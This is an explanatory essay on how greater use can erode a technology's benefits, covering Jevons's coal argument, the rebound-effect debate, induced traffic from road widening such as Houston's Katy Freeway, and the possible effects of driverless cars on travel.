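# When a technology's benefits are undone by its own uptake: driverless cars, road building and the shape of cities

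## What does it mean for a technology's uptake to undo its benefits?

When a technology makes an activity cheaper, faster or more pleasant, people usually do more of it. The extra activity can cancel some or all of the gain, or even outweigh it. Economists have argued about this pattern since the nineteenth century, first over coal and later over heating, lighting and driving. Transport planners noticed it separately when new roads filled with traffic. The pattern may recur with driverless cars, which could make car travel much easier.

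A commuter who dislikes driving forty minutes each way to an office in the city centre buys a driverless car. Now she can read or sleep on the way, and she stops paying for parking because the car can drive itself home. She is better off, but if everyone else in the city has the same car, the empty trips add traffic. In *Self-Driving Cars*, a 2015 post on the public-transport blog Human Transit, a father rides to work and sends the car home empty. It runs errands, fetches his daughter from school at three, drives back into the city in the evening, and circles the block for an hour while he shops. His commute alone now puts twice as many car trips on the road.

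A reader commented under the post that few people would send their cars home over a long distance. Cars wear out by the mile, the reader argued, so the return trip would double the cost of the commute, and it would be better to park somewhere cheap a short distance away. That seems right for some households but not others. The amount of extra driving depends on what it costs the person who orders it, and economists have terms for working that out.

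### Costs and responses

The generalised cost of a trip is its full cost to the traveller, including money, time and discomfort. Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, put fuel at 19 percent of the variable cost of car travel and the traveller's time at 45 percent. So a driverless car that burns as much fuel as the car it replaces can still lower the generalised cost of travel considerably by reducing the cost of the traveller's time.

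Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. If people drive 0.4 percent more for every 1 percent fall in the time cost of driving, the elasticity of driving with respect to time cost is -0.4. The minus sign means that the two move in opposite directions, and economists often leave it out.

Induced demand is travel that happens only because travel has become faster, cheaper or easier. It includes the commuter's new habit of visiting friends across town on a weeknight, but not a trip she would have made anyway and has moved from one road to another.

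The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that is lost because people use the improved technology more. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes it as one minus the ratio of actual to potential saving. If engineers expect a new engine to save 100 litres of fuel and it saves 70, the rebound is 30 percent. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total fuel use rises, which economists call backfire.

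The size of the rebound effect depends on which extra use is counted. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, distinguishes direct rebound, where the owner of an efficient car drives further, from indirect rebound, where the owner uses the money saved on petrol to buy a flight. Together they make up the economy-wide rebound. People who quote very different figures for the rebound effect are often referring to different types.

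Finally, an external cost is a cost that a user imposes on others and does not pay, such as delay, danger or pollution.

### Rebound, crowding and adaptation

Once everybody has the commuter's car, three different processes can eat into the benefit, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Rebound is the simplest case. When each mile takes less fuel, people drive more miles, which reduces the amount of fuel saved. This could happen with a single driver on an empty road, since it doesn't depend on drivers getting in each other's way or on trips getting worse.

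Crowding makes the trip itself worse. Suppose that one more car at rush hour delays 2,000 other drivers by a tenth of a second each. The new driver has caused 200 seconds of delay but feels almost none of it. She therefore makes the trip whenever it is worthwhile for her, even if the delay to others outweighs her gain. Human Transit compares congestion to the bread queues of the Soviet Union, where prices were too low and people had to wait instead. The comparison is a good one, but the post treats it as an example of induced demand, which blurs the distinction between underpricing and induced trips. Cheaper cars would lead people to make new trips even if drivers were charged for all the delay they caused, and an underpriced road can jam without any induced trips because the city has grown. Underpricing explains why people keep joining the queue even when another car does more harm than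 good.

Crowding discourages further use of a road, whereas rebound in fuel use has no such limit. As traffic slows, road travel becomes less attractive, and some people stay at home or take the train. Driverless cars probably weaken this effect, because someone asleep in the back seat minds a jam less than someone at the wheel and will tolerate a longer one.

Surroundings adapt to a technology over years. Once most households have a car, a supermarket can close its town-centre branch and open one at a motorway junction. The bus company loses passengers and then cuts its evening service. An employer picks a site that no train reaches. A commuter now needs her car for things she used to do without one. Lock-in is the state in which surroundings have adapted to a technology so far that doing without it is hard. Her car may run as well as when she bought it, but the alternatives have got worse,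 so comparing her trip by car with the same trip by bus today will overstate what the car has done for her.

Sorrell describes a nineteenth-century chain of this kind. Better steam engines pumped water out of coal mines and made coal cheaper. Similar engines blew air into blast furnaces, which cut the coal needed for a ton of iron. Cheaper iron made engines cheaper and helped to build railways, which carried coal and iron at lower cost and so raised demand for both. Each improvement made further use of coal more attractive.

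The difference matters in practice because a fuel tax acts directly on rebound but does much less for someone whose bus route has already closed.

### How much of a saving survives

Rebound is the easiest of these processes to calculate. Suppose that fuel is the only cost of driving and that a new engine cuts fuel per mile by 20 percent. The cost per mile also falls by 20 percent. If the elasticity of miles driven with respect to cost per mile is a constant $-e$, the miles driven change by a factor of $0.8^{-e}$. Fuel use is miles times fuel per mile, so it changes by a factor of $0.8^{1-e}$.

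| Elasticity | Miles driven | Fuel used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | down 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | up 2% | down 18% | 9% |
| 0.5 | up 12% | down 11% | 47% |
| 1 | up 25% | no change | 100% |
| 1.5 | up 40% | up 12% | 159% |

A more efficient engine saves fuel only if the elasticity is below one. At 0.5, extra travel cancels a little under half of the saving. At exactly one it cancels all of it, and at 1.5 drivers burn more fuel than before.

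For fuel, estimates for real drivers fall near the top of the table. Sorrell judged the direct rebound for cars in rich countries to be under 30 percent and perhaps closer to 10. Taiebat and colleagues, using a 2017 survey of American households, estimated the elasticity of driving with respect to fuel cost at about 0.1. Part of the reason is that driving has costs other than fuel, which the example left out. If fuel makes up 19 percent of the total cost, a 20 percent cut in fuel per mile lowers the cost of driving by less than 4 percent. Even with an elasticity of one with respect to total cost, people would drive only about 4 percent more, and fuel use would still fall by 17 percent.

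The same survey gave an elasticity of about 0.4 with respect to time cost, which automation can lower without any change to the engine. Taiebat and colleagues calculated that a 38 percent fall in time cost would be enough to cancel the energy saved by a 20 percent gain in fuel efficiency. The formula above roughly reproduces this result. The lower time cost raises miles by about 21 percent ($0.62^{-0.4}$) and the lower fuel cost per mile adds another 2 percent, which compounds to 24 percent more miles. At 80 percent of the old fuel per mile, total fuel use is 99 percent of what it was.

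This is a projection from a survey of people who drove ordinary cars, and the researchers had to infer the value of each household's time from its income. But it shows why estimates of rebound from better engines, which are mostly small, cannot simply be applied to automation.

### Jevons and coal

The argument is older than the car. In the 1860s some people in Britain worried that the country's coal would run out, and a common reply was that better engines and furnaces would make it last. The economist William Stanley Jevons gave a chapter of *The Coal Question* (1865) to rebutting this reply. He thought Britain used so much coal because it had learned to use it more economically.

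Jevons used blast furnaces to explain the mechanism. The coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average amount each burns. When furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, which attracts capital. The price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the older ones have saved. Jevons argued that even if this did not happen in a given trade, that trade's progress would still stimulate others that burned coal.

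His main evidence was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine was so wasteful that hardly anyone ran it, and Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The table in *The Coal Question* starts at about 5.6 million for the old atmospheric engines and ends at 80 million, a fourteenfold gain in less than a century. Over the same period, steam power spread from mine pumps to most of British industry.

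His other striking case was Scottish iron. The coal needed to make a ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal consumption had then risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

Cheaper smelting alone probably did not multiply the demand for iron by thirty. Railways and general industrial growth also raised demand, and an author whom Jevons quotes on the iron trade credited the new smelting method with only part of the increase. Jevons showed that efficiency and coal use had risen together, but he could not show how much coal Scotland would have burned if its furnaces had stayed wasteful. He also left household coal, about a third of national consumption, out of his claim. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes called the coal argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

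Jevons's remark about uses that almost pay for themselves is the part of his argument that has lasted best and applies most easily to travel. He expected the next great saving of fuel to go into steam ploughs, pumping sewage out to farmland and, above all, steamships, all of which were then nearly worth the cost. Similarly, cheaper travel has much more effect on the journeys people almost make than on those they already make without thinking.

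Later data on British lighting are even more dramatic but present the same difficulty. According to historical figures that Sorrell reproduces, lighting became about 1,000 times as efficient between 1800 and 2000, while the light used per person grew more than 6,500-fold. Energy used for lighting per person therefore rose about sixfold. These figures do not establish backfire, because income per person rose fifteenfold in the same period, fuel became cheaper, and nobody knows how much light the British of 2000 would have bought if they still had the lamps of 1800. Sorrell considers it meaningless to try to estimate this over so long a period.

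### The Khazzoom-Brookes debate

Economists paid little attention to Jevons's paradox for most of the following century. Daniel Khazzoom drew energy economists' attention to direct rebound in 1980, and Len Brookes revived the larger claim about whole economies. Saunders (1992) named the claim in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*. The postulate is that, with real energy prices fixed, efficiency gains raise energy consumption above what it would have been without them. Saunders showed that standard growth theory allows this under fairly reasonable conditions, but he did not claim to have proved that it happens.

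Theory alone cannot settle how large the rebound is. In Saunders's model, it depends largely on how readily firms replace labour and machines with energy when efficiency makes energy effectively cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. Stern derives the short-run rebound as $\sigma/(1-S)$, where $\sigma$ is this elasticity and $S$ is energy's share of production costs. If energy is 10 percent of costs, a $\sigma$ of 0.6 gives a rebound of 67 percent, which leaves a third of the expected saving, while a $\sigma$ of 1 gives 111 percent, which is backfire. Stern reports that some research places $\sigma$ between these two values, but that there is no consensus.

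Many advocates of energy efficiency considered rebound a distraction. Lee Schipper, who edited a special journal issue on it in 2000, compared it to the Loch Ness monster, though he also put its size at 10 to 40 percent. This account comes from *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, which was written by an ally of Saunders, so its description of the critics' motives deserves some caution. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner made a more careful opposing case in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, where they found little support for backfire in existing research. In *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, they suggested about 60 percent as a plausible upper bound for the total effect.

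Using data on American industry from 1960 to 2005, Saunders estimated in 2013 that increased energy use had offset about 60 percent of producers' energy savings. In six sectors, including electric utilities and mining, the increase exceeded the savings. Two critics objected that he had ignored regional differences in energy prices. According to Issues in Science and Technology, he reran the analysis with a wide range of prices and the result held.

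*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest recent count, covering 33 studies. The average rebound was 58 percent in the 21 studies that used simulation models of a whole economy and 71 percent in the 12 that used other methods. Three of those 12 had estimates above 100 percent. The reviewers acknowledge that these averages are crude, because results ran from about 12 percent to more than 200 percent when modellers varied their assumptions. Still, studies using very different methods found that, on average, around half or more of the expected energy savings were lost, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rebound is negligible. The evidence that backfire is the general rule is much weaker. *The rebound effect* (Stern, 2025) notes that some recent studies put the economy-wide figure around 100 percent and that more research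 is needed to confirm or refute them.

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whose efficiency improved. The low estimates come largely from households in rich countries, which already keep their rooms about as warm as they like. Producers can turn a saving into lower prices, more output and new products. Sorrell concluded that the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate "cannot be considered to have been verified", but he thought backfire more likely for technologies with many uses, such as steam engines and electric motors, when producers adopt them early in their development. He thought it unlikely for something like loft insulation. A driverless car has something in common with both kinds of technology. A household may buy it as a convenience, but the technology could also change freight, shopping and where people choose to live.

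### A matter of degree

Increased use does not necessarily cancel a technology's benefits. How much people respond to lower costs has to be measured case by case, as researchers have done for traffic on new roads. The response can also change over time. Sorrell expects direct rebound in home heating and car travel to fall in rich countries as people approach the amount of warmth and mobility they want. A rise in total use after an improvement is weak evidence that the improvement caused it, because populations and incomes usually grow at the same time. The extra use may not be a loss either, since the people making the additional trips presumably benefit from them.

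The size of the original improvement also matters. A modest increase in traffic can cancel out a slight gain in a road's speed. But if driverless cars crashed half as often per mile, people would have to travel twice as far in them before the number of crashes returned to its old level.

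## Does adding road capacity reduce congestion?

Road building is the best-documented case of an improvement in travel attracting extra use that reduces its benefit. When a city widens a motorway, trips become faster, more drivers use the road, and roadside counters record the traffic. Economists largely agree that new lanes attract a lot of traffic, but they disagree about whether it is enough to bring back the old delays.

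### Downs's law

The American economist Anthony Downs (1962), in *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion*, argued that on urban commuter expressways "peak-hour traffic congestion rises to meet maximum capacity". The United States had begun building its interstate highways only six years earlier, and drivers were already sitting in jams on new roads. Downs thought the jams were predictable from the way commuters choose how to travel, though to a commuter they looked like "abysmally bad foresight by highway planners" (Downs, quoted in Science Friday's *Why More Highway Lanes Means More Traffic*).

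Suppose a widened expressway saves ten minutes at eight in the morning. Drivers who used side streets switch to it. People who left home at half past six to beat the jam start leaving at half past seven, and some bus passengers decide to drive. More people switch as long as the expressway is quicker than what they did before, and each one slows it a little. Downs called these shifts of route, time and mode "triple convergence".

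Only the bus passengers add car trips. The others leave the side streets quieter and the rush hour shorter.

Downs's law is also narrower than people often assume. It predicts that the expressway will be full at rush hour, but a wider road can be full at a higher speed or for less of the morning. In the lecture *Downs's Law Revisited*, the urban economist Anas (2025) reports that Downs himself observed that adding capacity reduced congestion on both the expressway and competing streets. Later economists tested a stronger claim, the "fundamental law of highway congestion", which holds that traffic grows after an expansion until speeds return to their previous level.

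### Duranton and Turner's test

In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Duranton and Turner tested the stronger claim on 228 American metropolitan areas. They used federal records from 1983, 1993 and 2003, which give the length, number of lanes and average daily traffic of every stretch of interstate highway. From these they calculated each area's lane kilometres (length times number of lanes) and its vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the total distance vehicles drove.

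In the average area, interstate traffic more than doubled over the twenty years, while lane kilometres grew by only about 12 percent. Even if every new lane filled completely, they would together account for a small part of that growth. Other things also changed, including population, which rose by about a quarter.

Areas with more lanes have more traffic, but a simple comparison overstates the effect of the roads if planners build them where they expect traffic to grow. It understates the effect if governments build roads to prop up declining cities. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated the elasticity of traffic with respect to lane kilometres in several ways. An elasticity of one means that traffic grows in proportion to lane kilometres, so each lane ends up as busy as before.

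The estimate was 0.86 when comparing areas with each other, allowing for population and geography, and 1.00 when comparing changes within each area over a decade, which removes any permanent differences between cities. Neither method rules out that a city got its new road because its traffic was about to grow.

For that they needed instruments. An instrument, in this sense, is something that affects how many roads a city has but has no other influence on how much people drive there today. They used three:

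- The 1947 plan for the interstate network. Officials drew it to connect the main population centres of the time and to serve national defence, and the plan shows no sign of anticipating which cities would grow.
- The railway lines of 1898. Builders later turned many abandoned lines into roads.
- The routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, which looked for easy ways across the country. Highway engineers later wanted the same easy ground.

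The method uses only the part of a city's road stock that these old routes predict. The men who set out from Sacramento in 1849 were looking for a way to the Great Basin, so they did not choose their route to serve commuters in 1993. Their route might still be related to modern traffic for other reasons, since places on good routes grew into bigger cities. The method works only if the controls for population and geography account for this.

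With all three instruments, the elasticity was 1.03, which Duranton and Turner regard as their most defensible figure. This is higher than the estimate from the simple comparison, so if anything the country had been building its interstates where demand for travel was weaker. The standard error is 0.11, so values from about 0.8 to 1.25 are compatible with the data. Used alone, the 1947 plan gave 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the expeditions 0.75.

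For other major urban roads the elasticity was between 0.67 and 0.89, depending on the decade. The instruments did not predict where these roads were, so the figures come from simple comparisons and are less reliable.

### Who does the extra driving

Duranton and Turner estimate that adding 10 percent to the interstates of an average metropolitan area would raise interstate traffic there by 10.3 percent. They then worked out where the new traffic would come from.

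| Source | Share of the added traffic |
|---|---|
| Trucks | 19–29% |
| More driving by households already there | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other major roads | 0–10% |

The ranges are wide because the data are incomplete. In household surveys, people in areas with 10 percent more interstate drove about 1.1 percent more in total, but the surveys did not record which roads they used. This extra driving explains 9 percent of the new interstate traffic if people spread it over all their usual roads, and 39 percent if they did all of it on interstates. The upper ends of the four ranges add up to 99 percent, but the midpoints add up to only about two-thirds. Some of the new traffic is therefore unexplained unless most of the true shares are near the top of their ranges.

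Truck traffic responded most strongly, rising 23 percent with a 10 percent increase in interstate roads on the preferred estimate, perhaps because long-haul drivers favour places with good highways. If so, some of a city's new traffic has moved from roads in other cities. People who move to the city also bring their driving with them. A national road programme may therefore induce less driving than the figures for individual cities suggest.

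### Buses, trains and closed lanes

Under the fundamental law, the road space freed when some drivers switch to the bus should fill with other drivers, just as new road space does. Duranton and Turner tested this by adding the number of buses in service at peak times to their calculations. As an instrument for the number of buses, they used the vote for George McGovern, the Democratic candidate in the 1972 presidential election, because areas that favoured him expanded their bus services as federal funding for public transport was growing. They found that more buses had no consistent effect on interstate traffic.

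The American study had too few cities with light rail to study it separately, and buses get stuck in the same traffic as cars. *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2021) found that in Europe, lengthening the rail network by 1 percent reduced motorway traffic by about 0.5 percent, and by more in cities where underground lines made up much of the network. The instruments for this estimate were weak, so its size is doubtful, but it is a reason not to extend the American result for buses to trains.

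If adding lanes increases traffic, closing them should reduce it. Duranton and Turner looked at 115 cases in which an area lost more than 5 percent of its interstate lane kilometres in a decade, and found an elasticity of 0.82. At that rate, losing 10 percent of the lanes would cut interstate traffic by about 8 percent and leave the remaining lanes only slightly busier. Traffic therefore appears to fall when lanes are lost by nearly as much as it rises when they are added. However, Duranton and Turner suspected that many of these losses were temporary closures or errors in the records, and the test does not distinguish people who stopped driving from people who took another road.

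### The arithmetic of a wider road

How much traffic should a faster road attract? Suppose that travel time $T$ depends on traffic $V$ relative to capacity $C$, so that $T = (V/C)^b$, where $b$ is larger when delay builds up more steeply. Suppose also that people drive more when trips are quicker, so that $V = T^{-e}$, where $e$ is the elasticity of driving with respect to travel time. Substituting one into the other gives

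$$V = (V/C)^{-be}, \quad\text{so}\quad V^{1+be} = C^{be}, \quad\text{and}\quad V = C^{\,be/(1+be)}.$$

The elasticity of traffic with respect to capacity is therefore $be/(1+be)$. It approaches one as drivers become more responsive, but never reaches it. Engineers often use $b = 4$. The table gives the results of a 10 percent increase in capacity.

| $e$ | Elasticity of traffic to capacity | Traffic | Travel time |
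|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no change | down 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | up 3% | down 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | up 7% | down 12% |
| 1 | 0.80 | up 8% | down 7% |
| 5 | 0.95 | up 10% | down 2% |

For small changes, the elasticity in the second column is also the share of the time saving that extra traffic cancels. At $e = 1$, drivers lose about four-fifths of the saving. It would disappear almost entirely only if a 1 percent cut in travel time brought something like 5 percent more driving, and surveys of travellers suggest much weaker responses. Anas cites a 1978 study that put $e$ at 0.8 in Boston and 0.4 in Louisville, and later work with elasticities up to ten times lower.

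The formula leaves out free-flow time, the time a trip takes on an empty road, which widening can't reduce. A standard engineering formula includes it, putting travel time at free-flow time multiplied by $1 + 0.15(V/C)^4$, where $V$ is traffic and $C$ is capacity. When traffic equals capacity, a trip takes only 15 percent longer than on an empty road, and 1 percent more traffic adds only about 0.5 percent to travel time. The effective $b$ is then about 0.5 instead of 4. With $e = 1$, the elasticity of traffic to capacity drops from 0.80 to 0.34, and even $e = 5$ gives only 0.72. The road has to be badly overloaded before $b$ gets close to 4.

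This makes an elasticity of one harder to explain than it first appears, because many of the 228 areas were small and their roads were not jammed all day. One explanation is that drivers may be far more responsive in the long run than surveys indicate. Duranton and Turner took this view in their 2009 working paper. Its abstract, reproduced in Streetsblog's *Transit and Congestion* (2009), describes city-level demand for driving as "very elastic". Another explanation is that a new highway can be faster than the old road even when both are empty, and can open up land that was hard to reach. The suburbs that grow there add more traffic.

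Duranton and Turner's data are compatible, within the margin of error, with an elasticity a little above 0.8, in which case drivers would keep almost a fifth of the time saving.

### Japan, Europe and differences between cities

Hsu and Zhang (2014), in *The fundamental law of highway congestion revisited*, repeated the exercise for Japan's national expressways and found elasticities between 1.24 and 1.34. The formula above cannot produce a figure over one, so quicker trips on the same road cannot fully explain the result. Hsu and Zhang attribute much of it to a "coverage effect", in which longer roads reach more places and so draw traffic that extra lanes on an existing road would not. If the effect is strong enough, speeds can end up lower than before the expansion.

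Garcia-López and colleagues studied 545 European cities between 1985 and 2005, using Roman roads as their main instrumental variable. Their preferred elasticity was 1.2, with an uncertainty range of about 0.6 to 1.8, and they acknowledge that most of their estimates are also consistent with a value as low as 0.7. They also tried to estimate the effects of lengthening and widening roads separately. Those estimates implausibly suggest that adding a lane in each direction throughout a city's network would more than triple its traffic.

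The elasticity was 1.9 in cities without tolled motorways but only 0.3 in cities that tolled all of them. Most of the tolls were meant to pay for construction rather than to manage traffic. However, if governments tended to toll particular kinds of road, such as the busiest, part of the difference may be due to the roads rather than the tolls, and the instrumental variables were again weak.

City Observatory, an American website that campaigns against widening urban highways, concludes from these studies in *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* that such projects are "futile". It treats an elasticity of one as a settled fact that applies everywhere. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, reanalysed Duranton and Turner's data and found that the elasticity varied widely around the average. They ranked metropolitan areas by their traffic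 relative to similar areas. The elasticity was 1.45 at the 10th percentile (those with relatively little traffic), 0.92 at the median and 0.80 at the 90th percentile.

On these estimates, new roads give some relief in the areas with the heaviest traffic, where people want it most. Chang and colleagues reason that much of the driving in a crowded city is commuting, which people do whether or not the road is clear, whereas a new highway in a quieter place makes many optional trips worthwhile. The formula implies the opposite, since worse congestion means a higher $b$ and therefore more induced traffic. For Chang and colleagues to be right, drivers in crowded cities would have to be much less responsive. That is possible, but their evidence for the busiest cities is weak. A second statistical method gave similar results for most of the range, but at the 90th percentile it gave an elasticity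 of -0.74, which is so uncertain that it is consistent with no effect. Their simulation of Greater Los Angeles gave 0.32, but that figure depends on their assumptions about how people choose trips.

### Traffic and delay

None of these studies measured how long trips took, which Anas considers a basic mistake. He argues that VMT measures how heavily people use the roads, and that lane kilometres are a poor measure of how much traffic the roads can carry.

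Anas also argues from theory that delay cannot return in full. Suppose a city widens the road between a suburb and the business district. The trip gets shorter, so people move to the suburb and the road begins to fill up again. But they move because the trip is shorter, and their arrival raises land prices and lowers wages, so the inflow stops before the trip is as slow as it used to be. Anas works through eight versions of this example, with different road layouts and labour markets, and widening reduces congestion in all of them. In his simulation of Chicago, adding 20 percent more road capacity over thirty years, mostly in the outer suburbs, increases VMT by only 2 percent.

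The objection about measurement is fair, but it doesn't refute the elasticity of one. In Anas's own formula for travel time, delay depends on traffic divided by capacity, so if both rise by 10 percent, delay stays the same. His claim that new roads cut delay therefore requires that the true elasticity is below one, or that daily totals for a whole metropolitan area miss what happens on particular roads at rush hour, both of which are plausible.

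Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024) build on his theory in *Highway traffic in Britain* and run into the same difficulty. They found that between 2001 and 2020 population and employment grew proportionally less than road capacity, and inferred that driving had not become more costly. But they also found that traffic grew proportionally more than capacity, which put more vehicles on each lane and so probably slowed drivers down.

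Direct measurements of speed are more informative. Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik (2023), in *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?*, used detectors buried in Dutch motorways to follow traffic for six years after widening. An earlier version, summarised by the Tinbergen Institute (2020), reported that traffic on the widened stretches rose by 30 percent and speed by 25 percent, which would cut travel time on them by a fifth. Both gains lasted all six years. Ossokina and colleagues calculate that the benefits in that period alone repaid 40 percent of the construction cost. This is good evidence that induced traffic need not cancel a gain quickly. It is compatible with Duranton and Turner's result, because they compared traffic over decades and drivers may take longer than six years to fill a road.

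On the M25, the motorway that encircles London, the gain disappeared much sooner. Metz (2021), in *Economic benefits of road widening*, reports that traffic on a widened section had risen by up to 23 percent two to three years later, and that after the first year speeds were no higher than before the widening. This result comes from a single section of a very busy road, so it is a weaker guide to widening in general than the Dutch average, but governments are most tempted to widen roads of this kind.

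Some of the traffic on a widened road has moved there from other roads. KiM, a Dutch government research institute, reported in *Induced demand lower than previously found* that daily traffic on and around new motorway lanes rose by 5 percent between 2011 and 2014, while traffic on nearby main roads fell by 8 percent. It estimated that about a quarter of the added motorway traffic had come from those roads. Duranton and Turner found less diversion, at most a tenth. The difference matters when judging a project, because a count of cars on the new lanes leaves out the benefit to people who live on the roads that became quieter.

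### Houston's Katy Freeway

The Katy Freeway runs west from the centre of Houston. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's profile *Katy Freeway Reconstruction*, engineers designed it in the 1960s for about 80,000 vehicles a day. Forty years later it carried nearly three times as many, and congestion lasted up to eleven hours a day. Texas rebuilt it over five years for $2.8 billion, finishing in 2008. The rebuilt freeway has up to 23 lanes.

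Two sets of travel times are in circulation:

| Period | Trip | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008, before completion | 20 miles between the suburbs and the West Loop | 36 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Soon after completion | the same | 3 to 26 minutes saved | 6 to 17 minutes saved |
| 2011 to 2014 | two segments of the freeway | up 25 minutes (30%) | up 23 minutes (55%) |

The figures for 2008 and for the savings after completion, which Houston Press reported from a study for the Texas transportation department, need to be interpreted carefully. Twenty miles at 60 miles an hour takes 20 minutes, so a saving of 26 minutes is possible only for trips that had been much slower than average. In June 2008 the freeway was also in the last months of a five-year rebuild, and roadworks may have made it slower than before the project began.

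The increases from 2011 to 2014 come from Houston's official traffic data and appeared in Streetsblog's *Lobbyist Holds Up Spectacular Example of the Futility of Widening Highways* (2015). Streetsblog's *The 23 Lane Katy Freeway* (2015) reported a separate analysis of the same data by the local group Houston Tomorrow, which found that the outbound trip from downtown took 51 percent longer in 2014 than in 2011. The same article quotes John Culberson, a Houston congressman, boasting that the project was "moving more cars in less time".

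Both sides could be right about the years they chose. Trips became faster when the road opened and much slower a few years later. The published figures do not establish City Observatory's further claim that within three years of the expansion commutes were longer than before it. The later series starts three years after the road opened, so it has no baseline from before the widening. The two sets of travel times also cannot be compared directly, because Houston Tomorrow's trip started downtown and the 2008 trip ended at the West Loop, several miles short of downtown.

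Supporters of the widening replied that the region was growing and that delays would have been even worse without the project. According to The New Atlantis' *If You Build It, Will They Come?*, Texas officials make a similar case for widening Interstate 35 through Austin, where they expect the population to double by 2045. Daniel Hertz of City Observatory answered that population growth is itself "profoundly shaped" by roads, in a passage that Swamplot's *Which Came First* (2016) quotes. He has a point, since the widening made it easier to live far out along the freeway. But Duranton and Turner attributed at most a fifth of new interstate traffic to people moving in, and Houston would surely have grown somewhat anyway. Separating the effects of the widening from those of growth that would have happened anyway would require travel times for the same stretch from before 2003, and a similar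 corridor that Texas had not widened.

Some drivers on the Katy Freeway still get a quick trip by paying to use the toll lanes that run alongside the free ones on the rebuilt road. Goodin, Benz and colleagues found in *Katy Freeway* that the toll lanes saved about 5 minutes in the morning and 14 in the afternoon, and that their advantage grew as traffic increased.

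## What did mass car ownership do to cities and to travel time?

Studies of new roads usually follow traffic for a few years or, at most, a couple of decades. People have owned cars for more than a century, which is long enough to see how cities adapted to them.

### From 8,000 vehicles to 298 million

In 1900 Americans had about 8,000 motor vehicles, or one for every 9,500 people. By 2024 they had 298 million, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) in *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026).

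| Year | Vehicles | Vehicles per 100 people | Miles driven per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 18 million | 16 | 900 |
| 1950 | 49 million | 32 | 3,000 |
| 1970 | 108 million | 53 | 5,300 |
| 1990 | 189 million | 76 | 8,400 |
| 2024 | 298 million | 88 | 9,700 |

The totals include trucks and buses, and the per-person figures divide them by the census population. Between 1950 and 1984 the average vehicle's yearly mileage rose from about 9,300 to 10,000, while the number of vehicles more than tripled. Most of the growth in driving therefore came from people acquiring cars rather than from owners driving each car further. By 2022 only 8 percent of households had no vehicle, and 20 percent had three or more.

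Car ownership spread later in other rich countries than in the United States, and levelled off at a lower rate. About one British household in seven had a car in 1951, and more than three-quarters of those in England and Wales had one at the 2021 census. The US Department of Energy counted 591 vehicles per thousand people in Western Europe in 2014, against 816 in the United States. China had 105, five times as many as ten years earlier.

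American commutes have become longer. The average trip to work took 21.7 minutes in 1980, when the census series began, and 26 minutes in 2014 (Ingraham 2016, *This is how much time Americans spend commuting to work*). It reached a record 27.6 minutes in 2019 (Census Bureau 2021). It fell to 25.6 during the pandemic and was back up to 27.2 in 2024, according to census figures in Newswav's *Affordable housing is to blame for your long and costly commute*.

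### Is travel time constant?

Yacov Zahavi, a transport researcher who worked at the World Bank in the 1970s, compared travel surveys from cities around the world and found that travellers spent an average of a little over an hour a day travelling, whether they went quickly or slowly. If people have a fixed "travel time budget", they use any increase in speed to go further.

The physicist Marchetti extended the idea to history in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994). Someone who walks at 5 kilometres an hour for half an hour and then walks home can reach anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of home, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Marchetti found that Greek villages have territories of about this size and that the walls of ancient cities enclosed no more. Berlin had a radius of 2.5 kilometres in 1800. Its radius grew with horse trams, electric trams and underground trains,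 and reached about 20 kilometres once people had cars that averaged 40 kilometres an hour.

The match is striking, but Marchetti measured the size of places and inferred travel times from it. A city's size also depends on how many people live there and how much space they can afford. He attributed the pattern to instinct, noting that even prisoners serving life sentences walk for an hour a day, but prison timetables are probably a better explanation for that.

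Surveys of how people spend their days are better evidence. Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues (2025), in *Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption*, collected them for 43 countries with more than half the world's population. People travelled for an average of 1.3 hours a day, or about 1.1 hours excluding the working hours of drivers and pilots. Travel time did not rise or fall significantly with national income, although people in rich countries travel much faster. But national averages varied widely for a supposed constant, from 0.8 hours in Morocco to 1.8 in South Korea.

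Individual travel times vary far more. Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or Not TTB, that is the Question*, reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant "except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level". It depends on income, sex, employment, car ownership and the density of the neighbourhood. Many of the older surveys left out walking, which took up 30 to 40 percent of travel time in Britain in the 1970s. When someone who used to walk to work starts driving, such a survey records an increase in travel time, even if the trip is now quicker.

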